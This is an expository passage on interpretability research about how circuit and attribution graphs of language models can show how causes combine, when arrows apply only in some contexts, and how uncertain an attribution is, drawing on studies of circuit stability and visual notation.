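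In the indirect-object task, GPT-2's "name mover" heads promote the correct name, and some backup heads take over only when researchers ablate the name movers. An OR label correctly shows that either group can do the job, but it doesn't show that one normally keeps the other inactive. Heimersheim and Nanda add that backups usually compensate only in part, by about 70% in one study. Ablating the name movers therefore still has a visible effect, so the cut-off may determine whether their arrows look like OR or ADDER.

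Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, show how misleading separate tests can be here. When they ablated one group at a time, the name movers had an effect of only 0.14, against 0.74 for the backups. When they averaged over runs that held various later components at their normal values, so that these couldn't compensate, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. This method corrects the ranking without anyone having to choose a set of gates in advance, but a ranking doesn't show how the components combine.

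### Marks that show how causes combine

The simplest way to show how inputs combine is to mark the receiving node with a symbol, such as ∧ for AND, ∨ for OR or + for a sum. The reader can then tell whether C would still be active without one of its inputs. One symbol is enough for any number of inputs, as long as they all combine in the same way. If C needs either D alone or A and B together, the graph needs an intermediate AND node, which readers might mistake for a component of the network.

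A gate mark makes it easier to work out the output from the inputs than the inputs from the output. *Exploring Structures of Inferential Mechanisms through Simplistic Digital Circuits* (2025) compares an AND gate to the rule "if A and B, then C". In logic, this rule also means that if C is off, at least one of A and B must be off, but the paper notes that a digital circuit can't directly implement this reversed rule because it has no single definite result. Similarly, a reader who sees that C is off can't tell from the gate whether A, B or both are off.

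A joining arc drawn across a group of arrows shows that they are sufficient together, without adding an extra node. An arrow without an arc is sufficient alone. In the example with D, an arc joins the arrows from A and B, and D's arrow has none, so the reader can see at once which combinations turn C on. But if any two of three inputs are enough, the diagram needs three overlapping arcs, and if any five of ten are enough, it needs 252. Arcs also can't show a veto without another mark for "not".

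A truth table beside the node can describe any mechanism whose inputs are on or off, including an exclusive-or, a veto or a sum. The reader only has to look up the relevant row. The table has four rows for two inputs but 1,024 for ten, even for an AND that a single symbol could express.

| Mark | What the reader can see | Size for n inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gate mark | Whether C can do without an input | One symbol, if all combine in the same way |
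| Joining arcs | Which groups of inputs are sufficient | One arc per smallest sufficient group of two or more |
| Truth table | C's value for each combination | 2^n rows |

The maker can also state the gates in logical sentences. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this to work out which neurons to edit so that a model loses harmful knowledge but keeps other abilities. An AND or OR with n inputs needs only n + 1 clauses, but each clause is either true or false, so the clauses can't express a sum. *CLUE* therefore treats a sum as an OR in the circuit to be disabled and as an AND in the one to be kept. This is cautious, because it assumes that disabling a sum requires removing every input and that preserving it requires keeping them all.

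*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by much the same group, applies these logical circuits to two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. It warns against concluding that two tasks compete for a component just because it appears in both of their circuits. If the shared component is one input to an OR, one of the tasks may be able to do without it.

A gate mark also specifies the output for every combination of inputs, including those nobody has tested. In a truth table, the maker can put a question mark in the untested rows. The researcher who saw only two runs would put one in each of the rows where only A or only B is on, where an OR would have a 1. Like the dashes in a feature table, the question marks can't show how one cell depends on another. A researcher who knows that C copies either A or B, but not which, has to add a note that exactly one of the two question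 marks stands for a 1.

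## Showing that a feature matters only in some contexts

A truth table can also show that an input matters only some of the time. If C is on exactly when A or B is on, A makes no difference while B is on but determines C's value while B is off. The arrow from A to C looks the same in both cases. A whole circuit can also vary from one prompt to the next, so a graph needs some way to show when its arrows apply.

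### Context-specific independence

Suppose a museum admits students free on Fridays and members free on other days, and everyone else pays. A language model has learned this rule and answers questions about who gets in free. On Fridays its answer depends only on whether the visitor is a student, and on other days only on whether the visitor is a member.

The name for this pattern is context-specific independence. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, a paper first published in 1996, define it in terms of probabilities. In its simplest form, X is independent of Y in the context c if

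P(X | Y, c) = P(X | c)

for every value of Y that can occur in that context. Ordinary conditional independence requires this for every value of the third variable. The museum's answer is independent of membership on Fridays but not on other days, so it meets the first definition and fails the second.

Bayesian networks are node-and-arrow graphs of uncertain quantities, with a table of probabilities at each node. Boutilier and colleagues point out that the arrows alone can express only independencies that hold for every value of the variables. The museum graph therefore needs arrows into "free" from "Friday", "student" and "member". The same arrows would also fit a museum that is free for visitors who meet any two of the three conditions, where student status and membership would both matter on every day.

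In such a graph, the arrow from "student" means that being a student matters in at least one context. Leaving the arrow out would mean that being a student doesn't matter in any context, which is a stronger claim.

Boutilier and colleagues recover the missing detail from the tables. They call an arrow vacuous in a context if its source makes no difference in that context. To read the museum graph for Fridays, one deletes the arrow from "member" and applies the usual rules to the rest. They prove that every independence found this way is real. A circuit graph usually has no such tables, so researchers have to find by experiment the contexts in which each arrow is vacuous.

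### What pooling hides

Researchers who want one graph for a whole task usually combine results from many prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which scores every arrow on each prompt, averages the scores, and adds arrows to the circuit, highest average first, until the circuit reproduces enough of the model's behaviour.

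Suppose a researcher tries the museum model on 100 prompts, ten of them about Fridays. In every prompt the visitor is both a student and a member, so the right answer is "free". The effect of ablating a feature is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't.

| Feature ablated | Effect on each of the 10 Friday prompts | Effect on each of the other 90 | Mean effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
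| Member | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Friday | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.2, the graph keeps "member" and drops "student", so it gives the wrong explanation for every Friday prompt. A feature that shifted every answer by 0.1 would have the same mean effect as "student" without ever determining the answer.

"Friday" disappears too, although it determines which rule applies. Without it the model switches to the other rule, but these visitors qualify under both. To detect the effect of "Friday", the researcher would need visitors who are students or members but not both.

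If half the prompts were about Fridays, "student" and "member" would each have a mean effect of 0.5, and the graph would keep both arrows. But it would not show that the two features never matter on the same day. So the mix of prompts determines whether the graph omits a conditional arrow or includes it as if it always applied.

Rai and colleagues produced the second error deliberately in Llama 3.1 8B, using two tasks. One was addition. The other was recalling what a box contained, from a prompt that listed several objects and their boxes. They looked for a circuit on each task alone and then on an equal mixture of the two. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1, and the model with everything ablated scores 0.

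| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, but it mostly combines the two single-task circuits. Of its arrows, 28% are in both of those circuits, 15% are only in the one for addition, 55% are only in the one for boxes, and 2% are in neither. A high score therefore doesn't show that a graph describes a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues add that averaging may recover only part of a mechanism that few examples use, which is what happened to "student".

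Counting votes instead of averaging would not keep "student" either, because it would appear in only 10% of the single-prompt graphs. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues partly avoid the problem by calculating how similar two features' roles are only over prompts where both features survived pruning. This stops the 90 irrelevant prompts from diluting the ten that matter, but the resulting average doesn't show how few prompts it came from. Reporting that "student" changed the answer on 10 of 10 Friday prompts and 0 of 90 others would be more informative.

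A graph of a single prompt has the opposite fault. For a Friday prompt, it would show a strong arrow from "student" to "free", but not whether that arrow would remain if the day were Tuesday or the wording were different. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) turned features up and down in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the effect on the output was sensitive to context.

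### How much circuits vary between prompts

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this variation on six tasks, from addition to multiple-choice exam questions, in five open models of two to four billion parameters. For each task, they extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts by keeping the 10% of nodes with the highest attribution scores. They then defined the task's circuit as the nodes that appeared in at least half of those 1,000 circuits.

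They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as nodes and once with individual neurons. They also used two attribution methods, so each cell below has two figures.

| Nodes | Median share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads and MLPs | 88.6%, 78.4% | 0.7, 5.4 points |
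| Neurons | 3.9%, 4.5% | 29.4, 26.8 points |

If the nodes had been random, the first column would be about zero, because no node would appear in half the prompts. The actual figure, about 4%, is higher but still very small. Most of the neurons in one prompt's circuit appear only for that prompt or for a minority of similar prompts.

The heads and MLPs recur much more, but this is partly because every task needs them. Ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. In one of the Llama models, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLPs, which may do work that any prompt requires. So a coarse graph can look stable because it isn't specific to the task. A detailed graph is more specific, but it changes with the prompt.

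Li and Subramani also ran a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B with learned features and got results close to those for neurons. Their features came from a different kind of network than the transcoders used to build attribution graphs, but it still seems likely that many nodes in one prompt's attribution graph would be missing from the graph for a different prompt.

Some of the variation comes from the methods. With heads and MLPs as nodes, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, where 1 means identical. Under one of the methods, circuits for two *different* tasks overlapped by 0.56.

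Differences between prompts can also be quite orderly. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits for the indirect-object task, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. The prompts use 15 wordings and two orders of names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name mentioned, but it is the first if Kelly is mentioned before Jack in the opening sentence.

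GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups, one for each order, and wording made little difference. The circuits of Pythia-160M, another small open model, fell into more groups, which were smaller and matched differences in wording. A researcher therefore can't tell from the task alone which contexts a graph should distinguish.

### Whether different graphs mean different mechanisms

Two graphs with different arrows may still describe the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model is given a sequence of words A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again, and has to produce D. The rule is the same for any words, so they varied only how common the words were.

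The experiment used four word-frequency bands and a control set that followed natural frequencies. Three extractions per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits. The circuits for rarer words were larger, and circuits for different bands had different arrows. Repeated extractions within one band also produced different arrows, and the arrows found only in one band's circuit also helped on the other bands, so the differences did not establish that the circuits were specialised. In every model except the smallest, the arrows common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

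A negative result like this could mean that the tests were too weak. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or answering from memory. In six of these networks the two rules relied on different components, and the same tests detected the difference. In the main experiment, the tests could still have missed an advantage in accuracy below 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. The researchers also didn't test for differences between features within a component.

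Graphs can also look the same when the computation differs. In Franco and colleagues' traces, head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 moves the right name to the output whichever order the names come in. When the answer is the second name, the head receives a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer is the first name, it relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A graph that drew the head as a node with an unlabelled arrow into it would not show this difference. Franco and colleagues call such descriptions suggestive, since a language model both wrote and judged them.

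Running the circuit from one context on prompts from the other is a better test than comparing the drawings. Rai and colleagues did this for 136 pairs of task variants, across four tasks and three models. The variants in each pair shared a task but differed in wording, difficulty or subject. In 43 pairs both circuits worked on the other variant, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did.

The seven pairs are good evidence of different mechanisms. The 86 pairs are harder to interpret, because one mechanism may contain the other or the two may partly overlap. In one model, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts asking about the eighth. By contrast, Bayat Makou and colleagues note that Franco and colleagues didn't test whether their circuits transfer, so the evidence for two mechanisms in GPT-2 is mainly the different signals.

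Even a successful transfer doesn't prove the mechanism is the same. The mixed circuit for addition and boxes worked on both tasks because it contained the parts for each. Researchers need to start from circuits found separately in each context, which is difficult if they don't know what the contexts are.

Rai and colleagues tried to find the contexts by grouping prompts with similar attribution patterns. They set the number of groups in advance but formed them without using labels for which variant each prompt came from. For all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the method put the two variants mainly into different groups. For the remaining pairs, the circuits it produced were not consistently better separated than those from random groups. The method therefore seems useful for suggesting where to look when the circuits differ sharply, but it could easily miss a context that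 changes only a few arrows.

### Finding the condition inside the model

Sometimes the researcher knows the condition and wants to find where the model represents it. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, gave models the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number. They then ran another prompt and copied a layer's activity at the last token into the original run.

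"The number is above 5" and "the answer is dog" are hard to tell apart because they normally go together. The researchers separated them by also using a swapped rule, under which numbers above 5 give "cat". The original run uses the standard rule and a number above 5, so its answer is "dog".

| Source of the copied activity | Its answer | New answer if the layer carries the condition | New answer if the layer carries the answer word |
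| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard rule, number not above 5 | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, number above 5 | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, number not above 5 | dog | cat | dog |

The second and third rows distinguish the two possibilities. In Gemma 3 4B with English prompts, copying layers 20 to 22 nearly always gave the answers expected from the condition. From layer 23, the answers followed the word instead. Across three models and six languages, 17 of the 18 combinations met a criterion that Thavarasa and Sukumar had set in advance. The other scored 0.57, just below the required 0.6.

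The step from the condition to the answer was less general. A direction that swapped "dog" and "cat" almost perfectly had no useful effect on a new pair of answers. A graph of this model could have a node for "number above 5", which has its own experimental support. But the arrow out of that node should be labeled "if true, dog", since the evidence doesn't support the more general "if true, the first answer".

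These prompts state the museum's rule, and a model that had learned the rule in training instead might not represent "Friday" so neatly. Copying a whole layer's activity shows that the layer contains the information, but not which features carry it.

Gao and Gao (2026) published a graph with a condition of this kind in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They gave models of three to four billion parameters a list of sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant ones and "bar" for complaints, and asked for the label of a new sentence. In their account, a group of heads copies the label from matching examples, but only if some label has already appeared twice. Otherwise the heads attend mostly to the start of the prompt and favour no label. They tested this by using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether labels repeated, and by adding the "repeated" signal directly.

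In their graph, a dashed arrow into the heads represents this condition, which, according to the caption, allows the heads to read the labels. Without the caption, a reader could easily mistake the dashes for a weak or doubtful connection.

### Five ways to draw the condition

There are at least five ways to show that "student" matters on Fridays and "member" on other days.

| Notation | What to draw for the museum | Size with n yes-or-no conditions |
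| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate graphs | A "Friday" graph with an arrow from "student" and an "other days" graph with an arrow from "member" | Up to 2^n graphs |
| Labelled arrows | Both arrows in one graph, labelled "if Friday" and "if not Friday" | One label per conditional arrow |
| Gates | A box around each arrow, which "Friday" switches on or off | At least one box per condition |
| Tree of contexts | "Friday" at the top, with "student" on one branch and "member" on the other | Between n + 1 and 2^n endpoints |
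| Sentence | The Friday graph, with the caption "Friday prompts only" | One sentence per range |

**Separate graphs** can express any set of conditions that the maker can list. The reader can follow the arrows within each graph without thinking about the condition, so all the free rides of an unconditional graph remain, including the false ones. Differences between the graphs are easy to spot if each feature stays in the same position. Separate graphs would work well for GPT-2's two name orders, but three independent conditions can require eight graphs, and the reader has to compare all of them to find out what holds in every context.

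**Labelled arrows** keep everything in one graph, and a label can state any condition. But they weaken the free ride from a path, because the reader has to combine the labels along it to know whether it can be followed. If the arrow from A to B is labelled "if Friday" and the arrow from B to C is labelled "if not Friday", the drawing shows a route from A to C that is never open. Checking this becomes tedious when a path has five or six labels. The arrows in Franco and colleagues' graphs already have words on them, but these describe the signal, not when the arrow applies.

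A **gate**, unlike the AND and OR gates of logic, is a box around part of a graph. It switches that part on or off according to the state of a selector variable (Winn, *Modelling with gates*). *Gates* (Minka and Winn, 2008) introduced these boxes for factor graphs, which are drawings that break a probability calculation into parts. In the museum graph, "Friday" is the selector for both boxes.

A box can cover a whole subgraph, and one box inside another means that both conditions must hold. The reader can see this from the containment, much as with Euler circles, without combining labels. A reader can still trace a path through both the "Friday" box and the "not Friday" box, which is a false free ride, but the shared selector makes the mistake easier to notice. *Causality with Gates* (Winn, 2012) extended the standard rules for reading independence from a graph to graphs with gates. It also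 used gates to represent interventions, since intervening on a variable removes its usual causes.

Boxes work best when the conditions apply to separate or nested parts of the graph. If one condition governs the first two arrows in a chain of three and another governs the last two, their boxes have to overlap. With several such conditions, the drawing could become as hard to read as a Venn diagram with five classes.

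**A tree of contexts** gives the answer for every combination of inputs. Boutilier and colleagues use one to represent the table at a node. The museum's tree has four endpoints, while a full truth table has eight rows. Someone who knows the day can follow that branch and see which feature matters. Boutilier and colleagues prove that a feature makes no difference in a context if it is missing from all the branches that fit that context.

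The tree doesn't show every such fact, though. A visitor who is both a student and a member gets in free on any day, but the tree doesn't show this because "Friday" is at the top and so lies on every branch. A tree that began with "student" and "member" would show it, but would need six endpoints. In the worst case, the tree is as large as the truth table. For example, a tree for whether an odd number of ten features are on has 1,024 endpoints. A tree also describes the inputs to only one node, so it loses the free rides that come from following paths through the graph.

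**A sentence** in the caption can state any range, including one that nobody knows how to draw. It can also give counts, such as "10 of 10 Friday prompts and 0 of 90 others", which the other notations don't show unless someone adds them. But it leaves the graph and its free rides unchanged, so a reader who skips the caption will probably assume that the arrows always apply. If the arrows have different ranges, the caption becomes a list that the reader must match to the drawing arrow by arrow.

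When a circuit graph has one important condition, the best choices seem to be two graphs in the same layout or one graph with gates, in either case with a sentence giving the counts. Trees are better for showing a single node whose inputs matter in different contexts.

### Reading conditions in pictures and in text

No experiment seems to have compared these five notations for circuit graphs. The closest evidence comes from programming. *Comprehensibility of Visual and Textual Programs* (Green, Petre and Bellamy, 1991) compared conditional rules written as text with the same rules in LabVIEW, a language in which programmers connect boxes with wires.

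The study tested whether visual programs are simply easier to understand, and whether a notation helps when its structure matches the question. Readers had to work out either the result from given inputs (a forward question) or the inputs that would produce a given result (a backward question). The rule was presented in two forms, each in both text and pictures. One form led the reader through a series of choices, which should suit forward questions. The other listed the circumstances for each result, which should suit backward questions.

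People took longer with the visual programs than with text for both forms and both kinds of question, even when they had experience with LabVIEW. This is strong evidence that drawing a condition does not automatically make it clearer.

The finding transfers only partly to circuit graphs. It could reflect LabVIEW's way of drawing conditions. Readers in the experiment also had to work out a program's result, whereas people also use circuit graphs to trace influence through many nodes, and a list of sentences might be much worse for that. Still, the experiment gives a reason to put a complicated condition into words, even when the rest of the circuit is drawn.

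The distinction between forward and backward questions carries over more directly. "Does membership matter on a Friday?" is a forward question. It starts from the context, and a reader can follow the tree straight to the answer. The backward question, "When does membership matter?", starts from the arrow, where the reader can find the answer on a label. An experiment on circuit graphs should include both kinds of question, because a notation that does well on one could do badly on the other.

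## Showing that an attribution is uncertain

A label such as "if Friday" shows when an arrow applies, but the drawing looks the same whether the researcher is sure of the arrow or has found it only once, with one set of prompts and one cut-off.

### Five sources of doubt

| Source of doubt | What could happen to the arrow | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample of prompts | It may disappear with another hundred prompts of the same kind | Repeat the analysis on resampled prompts |
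| Pruning threshold | A stricter cut-off may delete it | Prune again with other cut-offs |
| Choice of ablation | Its effect may differ between zero ablation, mean ablation and other kinds | Repeat with another kind of ablation |
| Replacement model | It may describe the transcoder and not the language model | Intervene on the original model |
| Several circuits that fit | A circuit without it may reproduce the behaviour equally well | Search by other methods and compare the circuits |

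Using more prompts reduces only the uncertainty that comes from sampling. Even someone who knew the average effect of every arrow exactly might find two different circuits that fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, call this non-identifiability. They distinguish it from instability, where the circuit changes when someone repeats the analysis. Instability is easier to observe, but it can also come from small samples or rough approximations, so it doesn't prove that several circuits fit equally well.

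Real variation between contexts can also look like uncertainty about an attribution. In the museum example, the number of Friday prompts varies between samples, so the average effect of "student" may be above a cut-off in one sample and below it in another, even if the researcher knows exactly what the feature does on each prompt.

### Weak effects and uncertain effects

Suppose a researcher measures two arrows five times, each time with a fresh sample of prompts. An arrow's stability score is the fraction of its five measurements that pass the cut-off.

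| Arrow | Five scores | Mean | Stability, cut-off 0.05 | Stability, cut-off 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 0, 0, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The researcher is confident that P has a weak effect. Q may have a strong effect on some prompts, or its one high score may be due to chance. If line width shows the mean effect, the arrows for P and Q look identical.

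The stability score separates P and Q at the lower cut-off. At the higher cut-off, P scores below Q, although P's effect is much better known. The score shows how reliably an arrow stays above the cut-off, not how precisely its effect has been measured. A graph meant to show both strength and certainty needs two marks for each arrow.

Combining several methods can hide the same difference. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes an entry that merges the scores from three attribution methods into one score per arrow. If the merged score is an average, an arrow with scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 looks the same as one with scores of 0.9, 0 and 0.

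### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured instability with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method. From a dataset of prompts, they drew a new one of the same size at random, so that some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. They did this 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. They then compared every pair of circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of arrows the two circuits share divided by the number of different arrows they contain between them:

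J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|.

Two circuits of 100 arrows that share 89 contain 111 distinct arrows between them, so their index is 89/111, or about 0.80. The index is stricter than it may look, because replacing a shared arrow in one circuit with an arrow the other lacks both lowers the top number and raises the bottom one.

The researchers tentatively suggest a mean index above 0.8, from at least 100 resamples, as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Most of their own circuits fell well short of it.

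| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greater than | not listed | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Indirect object | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The overall mean was 0.561, roughly the score for two 100-arrow circuits that share 72 arrows. GPT-2's perfect score means little because its circuit had only one arrow. Without that score, the mean is about 0.50.

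Part of the instability comes from variation between prompts. When the researchers calculated the exact effect of ablating each arrow in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With a fast approximation, it was often larger than the mean. A search averages these scores and applies a cut-off, so a small change in an average can add or remove an arrow.

Fresh prompts from the same generator gave a mean index of 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80. New prompts changed the circuits less than resampling the old ones did, which seems odd. This may be partly because a bootstrap sample contains fewer distinct prompts, but the conditions may also have differed in other ways. On the indirect-object task, for example, the Llama 3.2 1B circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap condition and 15% with fresh prompts.

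A stable circuit can also be inaccurate. The agreement circuits for the Instruct model had the highest index of any in Llama, but they gave a different answer from the full model on 75% of prompts. The index counts all arrows equally, so a circuit with a few strong, constant arrows and many weak, changeable ones can look unstable throughout.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, describes circuits found by the same family of fast methods as highly stable across resamples. Both claims could be true, but of different datasets and circuit sizes. A researcher can't assume either one for a new circuit and should measure its stability directly.

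Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and varied the ablation method. For the greater-than task in the Instruct model, replacing activities with those from a corrupted prompt gave 16 arrows. Replacing them with averages gave 28, including all 16. Using a separate average for each position in the prompt gave 33, of which only 14 were among the 28. (These overlaps follow from the graph sizes and Jaccard indices in the paper.) So the choice of ablation alone can change a large part of the graph.

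Two variants of one attribution method gave an even clearer example of different circuits that fit about equally well. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, one variant found a circuit with 20 arrows and the other found a circuit with five, and only one arrow appeared in both. The first circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 11% of prompts, and the second's differed on 10%.

### Changing the pruning settings

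An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so there is no dataset to resample, but its pruning thresholds can vary. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, prunes the same attribution graph with B different settings and calculates the stability score

s(e) = (number of settings in which arrow e survives) / B.

The score sorts the arrows into three groups:

- **Core:** the arrow survives every setting, so s(e) = 1.
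- **Contingent:** it survives at least half of them, but not all.
- **Noise:** it survives fewer than half.

An arrow that survives six of nine settings scores 0.67 and is classed as contingent. If the researcher adds four stricter settings that all delete the arrow, its score falls to 6/13, or 0.46, and it is reclassified as noise, although the model has not changed. The groups therefore describe an arrow only relative to the settings the researcher chose.

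If each setting prunes more than the last, the core is just the graph from the strictest setting. Parekh avoids this by combining a strict threshold for nodes with a lenient one for arrows, and vice versa.

An arrow's stability partly reflects its strength, because pruning removes arrows with little influence. In one test, arrows that survived all 25 settings had an average influence about 70 times that of arrows that survived only one. It is less clear that stability predicts the effect of an intervention. The rank correlation between an arrow's stability and the effect of ablation was only 0.29, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. This figure comes from 20 prompts and three settings. The settings were apparently nested, so the stability score could do little more than sort the arrows into three bands of influence.

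Parekh got better results from another test, which copied the activity of the core nodes from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. Over 20 prompts, the average shift was 19.4 for core nodes, 6.8 for the same number of random nodes, and 1.6 for nodes matched to the core for influence. This is reasonable evidence that the core matters. The comparison with matched nodes is hard to interpret. It would suggest that stability matters in addition to influence, but there is no obvious reason for matched nodes to shift the output less than random ones.

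The experiments used models of one to two billion parameters and short factual prompts, such as questions about capitals. The method also has no formal guarantee about how many of its core arrows are false. The older statistical technique it adapts has one under certain assumptions, but these don't hold when a researcher picks the settings by hand.

### A guarantee against small changes to the data

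Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a guarantee in *Certified Circuits*, but it covers only one source of doubt. They delete each example from a dataset with a fixed probability, search for a circuit using the remaining examples, and repeat this 1,000 times. They certify a component as in the circuit if it appears in more than, say, 95% of the runs, after allowing for sampling error, certify it as out if it is missing from more than 95%, and abstain otherwise.

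The guarantee applies to any combination of up to r changes to the dataset, where a change means adding, removing or replacing one example. It holds with 99.9% confidence, and only for components that the method certified as in or out.

In the default setting for image models, the method deletes each example with a probability of 60%. Suppose someone replaces one example. The method deletes that example in 60% of runs anyway, so the replacement can affect at most 40% of them. A component that appeared in more than 95% of runs must still appear in more than 55%, which is a majority. With two replacements, the method deletes both in only 36% of runs, so the other 64% could change and the majority is no longer safe. The guarantee therefore covers one change. In general,

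r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋,

where τ is the required share of runs, p is the probability of deletion, and the brackets mean rounding down. Deleting 99% of the examples gives r = 59, the largest value Anani and colleagues report, but then the dataset has to be large enough for the search to work on the remaining 1%.

Anani and colleagues say that the decision stays the same. This calculation supports a slightly weaker claim, because a component could keep its majority but fall below 95% on the changed dataset, and the method would then abstain.

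The guarantee doesn't cover a different kind of ablation, another search method or more than r changes. If a search picks the same wrong arrow every time, the method will certify it. Still, leaving out unstable components seems to do little harm and sometimes helps. On three language tasks in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits were as accurate as the ordinary ones, with 38% to 75% fewer arrows. In an image model's circuit for digital watches, the certified components responded to watch faces and dials, while those the method abstained on mostly responded to things like hands and wrists.

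A drawing of the certified circuit leaves out both the components certified as outside it and those on which the method abstained. A reader can't tell the two groups apart unless the drawing marks the abstentions.

### Two arrows that each appear half the time

Suppose a researcher repeats an analysis 100 times, and the arrows from A to C and from B to C each appear in 50 of the resulting circuits. That could happen in several ways.

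| Pattern | Both arrows | Only A's | Only B's | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always together | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Always alternating | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Independent | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Each arrow has a stability score of 0.5 in every row, so a graph that marks each arrow with its own score looks the same in all three cases. But if the arrows alternate, C has exactly one of the two inputs in every circuit, whereas if they appear together, C has neither in half the circuits. The arrows could easily alternate when C computes the OR of A and B, since some searches keep only one arrow into an OR gate.

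Combining the circuits from different runs can make this worse. If each run finds one of two arrows into C, but not always the same one, a graph of only the arrows found in every run has no arrow into C, even though every run found one. Including every arrow found in any run gives a graph with both arrows, a combination that no run found.

Méloux and colleagues' results include a pair like this. They varied the prompts and several settings for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small and obtained 330 circuits. The two arrows, one into an attention head in layer 7 and the other into the last MLP, each appeared in exactly 165 circuits. Their frequencies don't show whether these were the same 165.

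The problem also affects paths. If three arrows in a chain each appear in 80% of runs, the whole chain may appear in anywhere from 40% to 80% of them. A reader who multiplies the scores gets 51%, but this assumes that the arrows appear independently.

This is the problem of alternatives again. Dashes or shading can only qualify each arrow separately, so they can't show "A's arrow or B's, but not both." A link between the two arrows, like Peirce's line, would show it. But the 464 arrows that appeared in at least one of the 330 circuits form 107,416 pairs, and even complete information about pairs isn't always enough. Suppose there are three arrows and four equally common circuits. One circuit might have no arrows while each of the others has a different two, or one might have all three while each of the others has a different one. Either way, each arrow appears in half the circuits and each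 pair in a quarter, so those frequencies don't show whether all three arrows ever appear together.

Medical statisticians have a similar difficulty when they rank treatments. Liang Zhen and Béliveau (2026), in *Visualizing Joint Ranking Distributions in Network Meta-Analysis with Hammock Plots*, note that most displays summarise each treatment's possible ranks separately. Their hammock plots show how the ranks of neighbouring treatments occur together. A researcher could do much the same for a few important arrows by drawing a column for each arrow and bands between the columns to show how many runs contain both arrows, only one or neither.

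### Reading certainty from a line

Most proposals for drawing uncertain graphs change the appearance of each line. *Representing Uncertainty in Graph Edges* (Guo, Huang and Laidlaw, 2015) tested how well this works when the same line also shows strength. The 20 participants were students with little experience of such graphs. Each graph had 18 nodes and 25 lines, with five levels of strength and five of certainty. Width, hue or colour saturation showed strength, while lightness, blur, transparency or grain (how broken the line was, as with dashes) showed certainty.

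In one task, participants had five seconds to decide whether any line had a given level of strength or certainty. In the other, they had three seconds to decide which of two graphs was stronger or more certain overall.

Blur made width hard to read. When the levels were easy to tell apart, participants judged width 21.7 percentage points more accurately if lightness showed certainty than if blur did. But they judged certainty from lightness 14.6 points less accurately when hue showed strength than when width did. So if a circuit graph shows strength by width, it would be better to show certainty by dashes, lightness or transparency than by blur. Guo and colleagues also report that in an earlier study, *Sketchiness as a Visual Variable to Depict Qualitative Uncertainty*, participants judged uncertainty more accurately from dashes than from blur.

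The experiment leaves largely untested whether readers confuse weak effects with uncertain ones, because participants knew which property to look for and had a key to both. Guo and colleagues say it remains open whether people can judge the two together, for example to find a line that is both strong and certain. Readers of a circuit graph often have to do this, and someone who skips the key could easily mistake a faint line for a weak effect.

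Dashes are also ambiguous, because researchers use them for different things. The dashed arrow in Gao and Gao's graph represents a condition, while Parekh's dashed arrows are contingent ones. A condition can be certain, and an uncertain arrow can apply to every prompt, so a graph that shows both conditions and uncertainty needs a separate mark for each.

### Printed intervals

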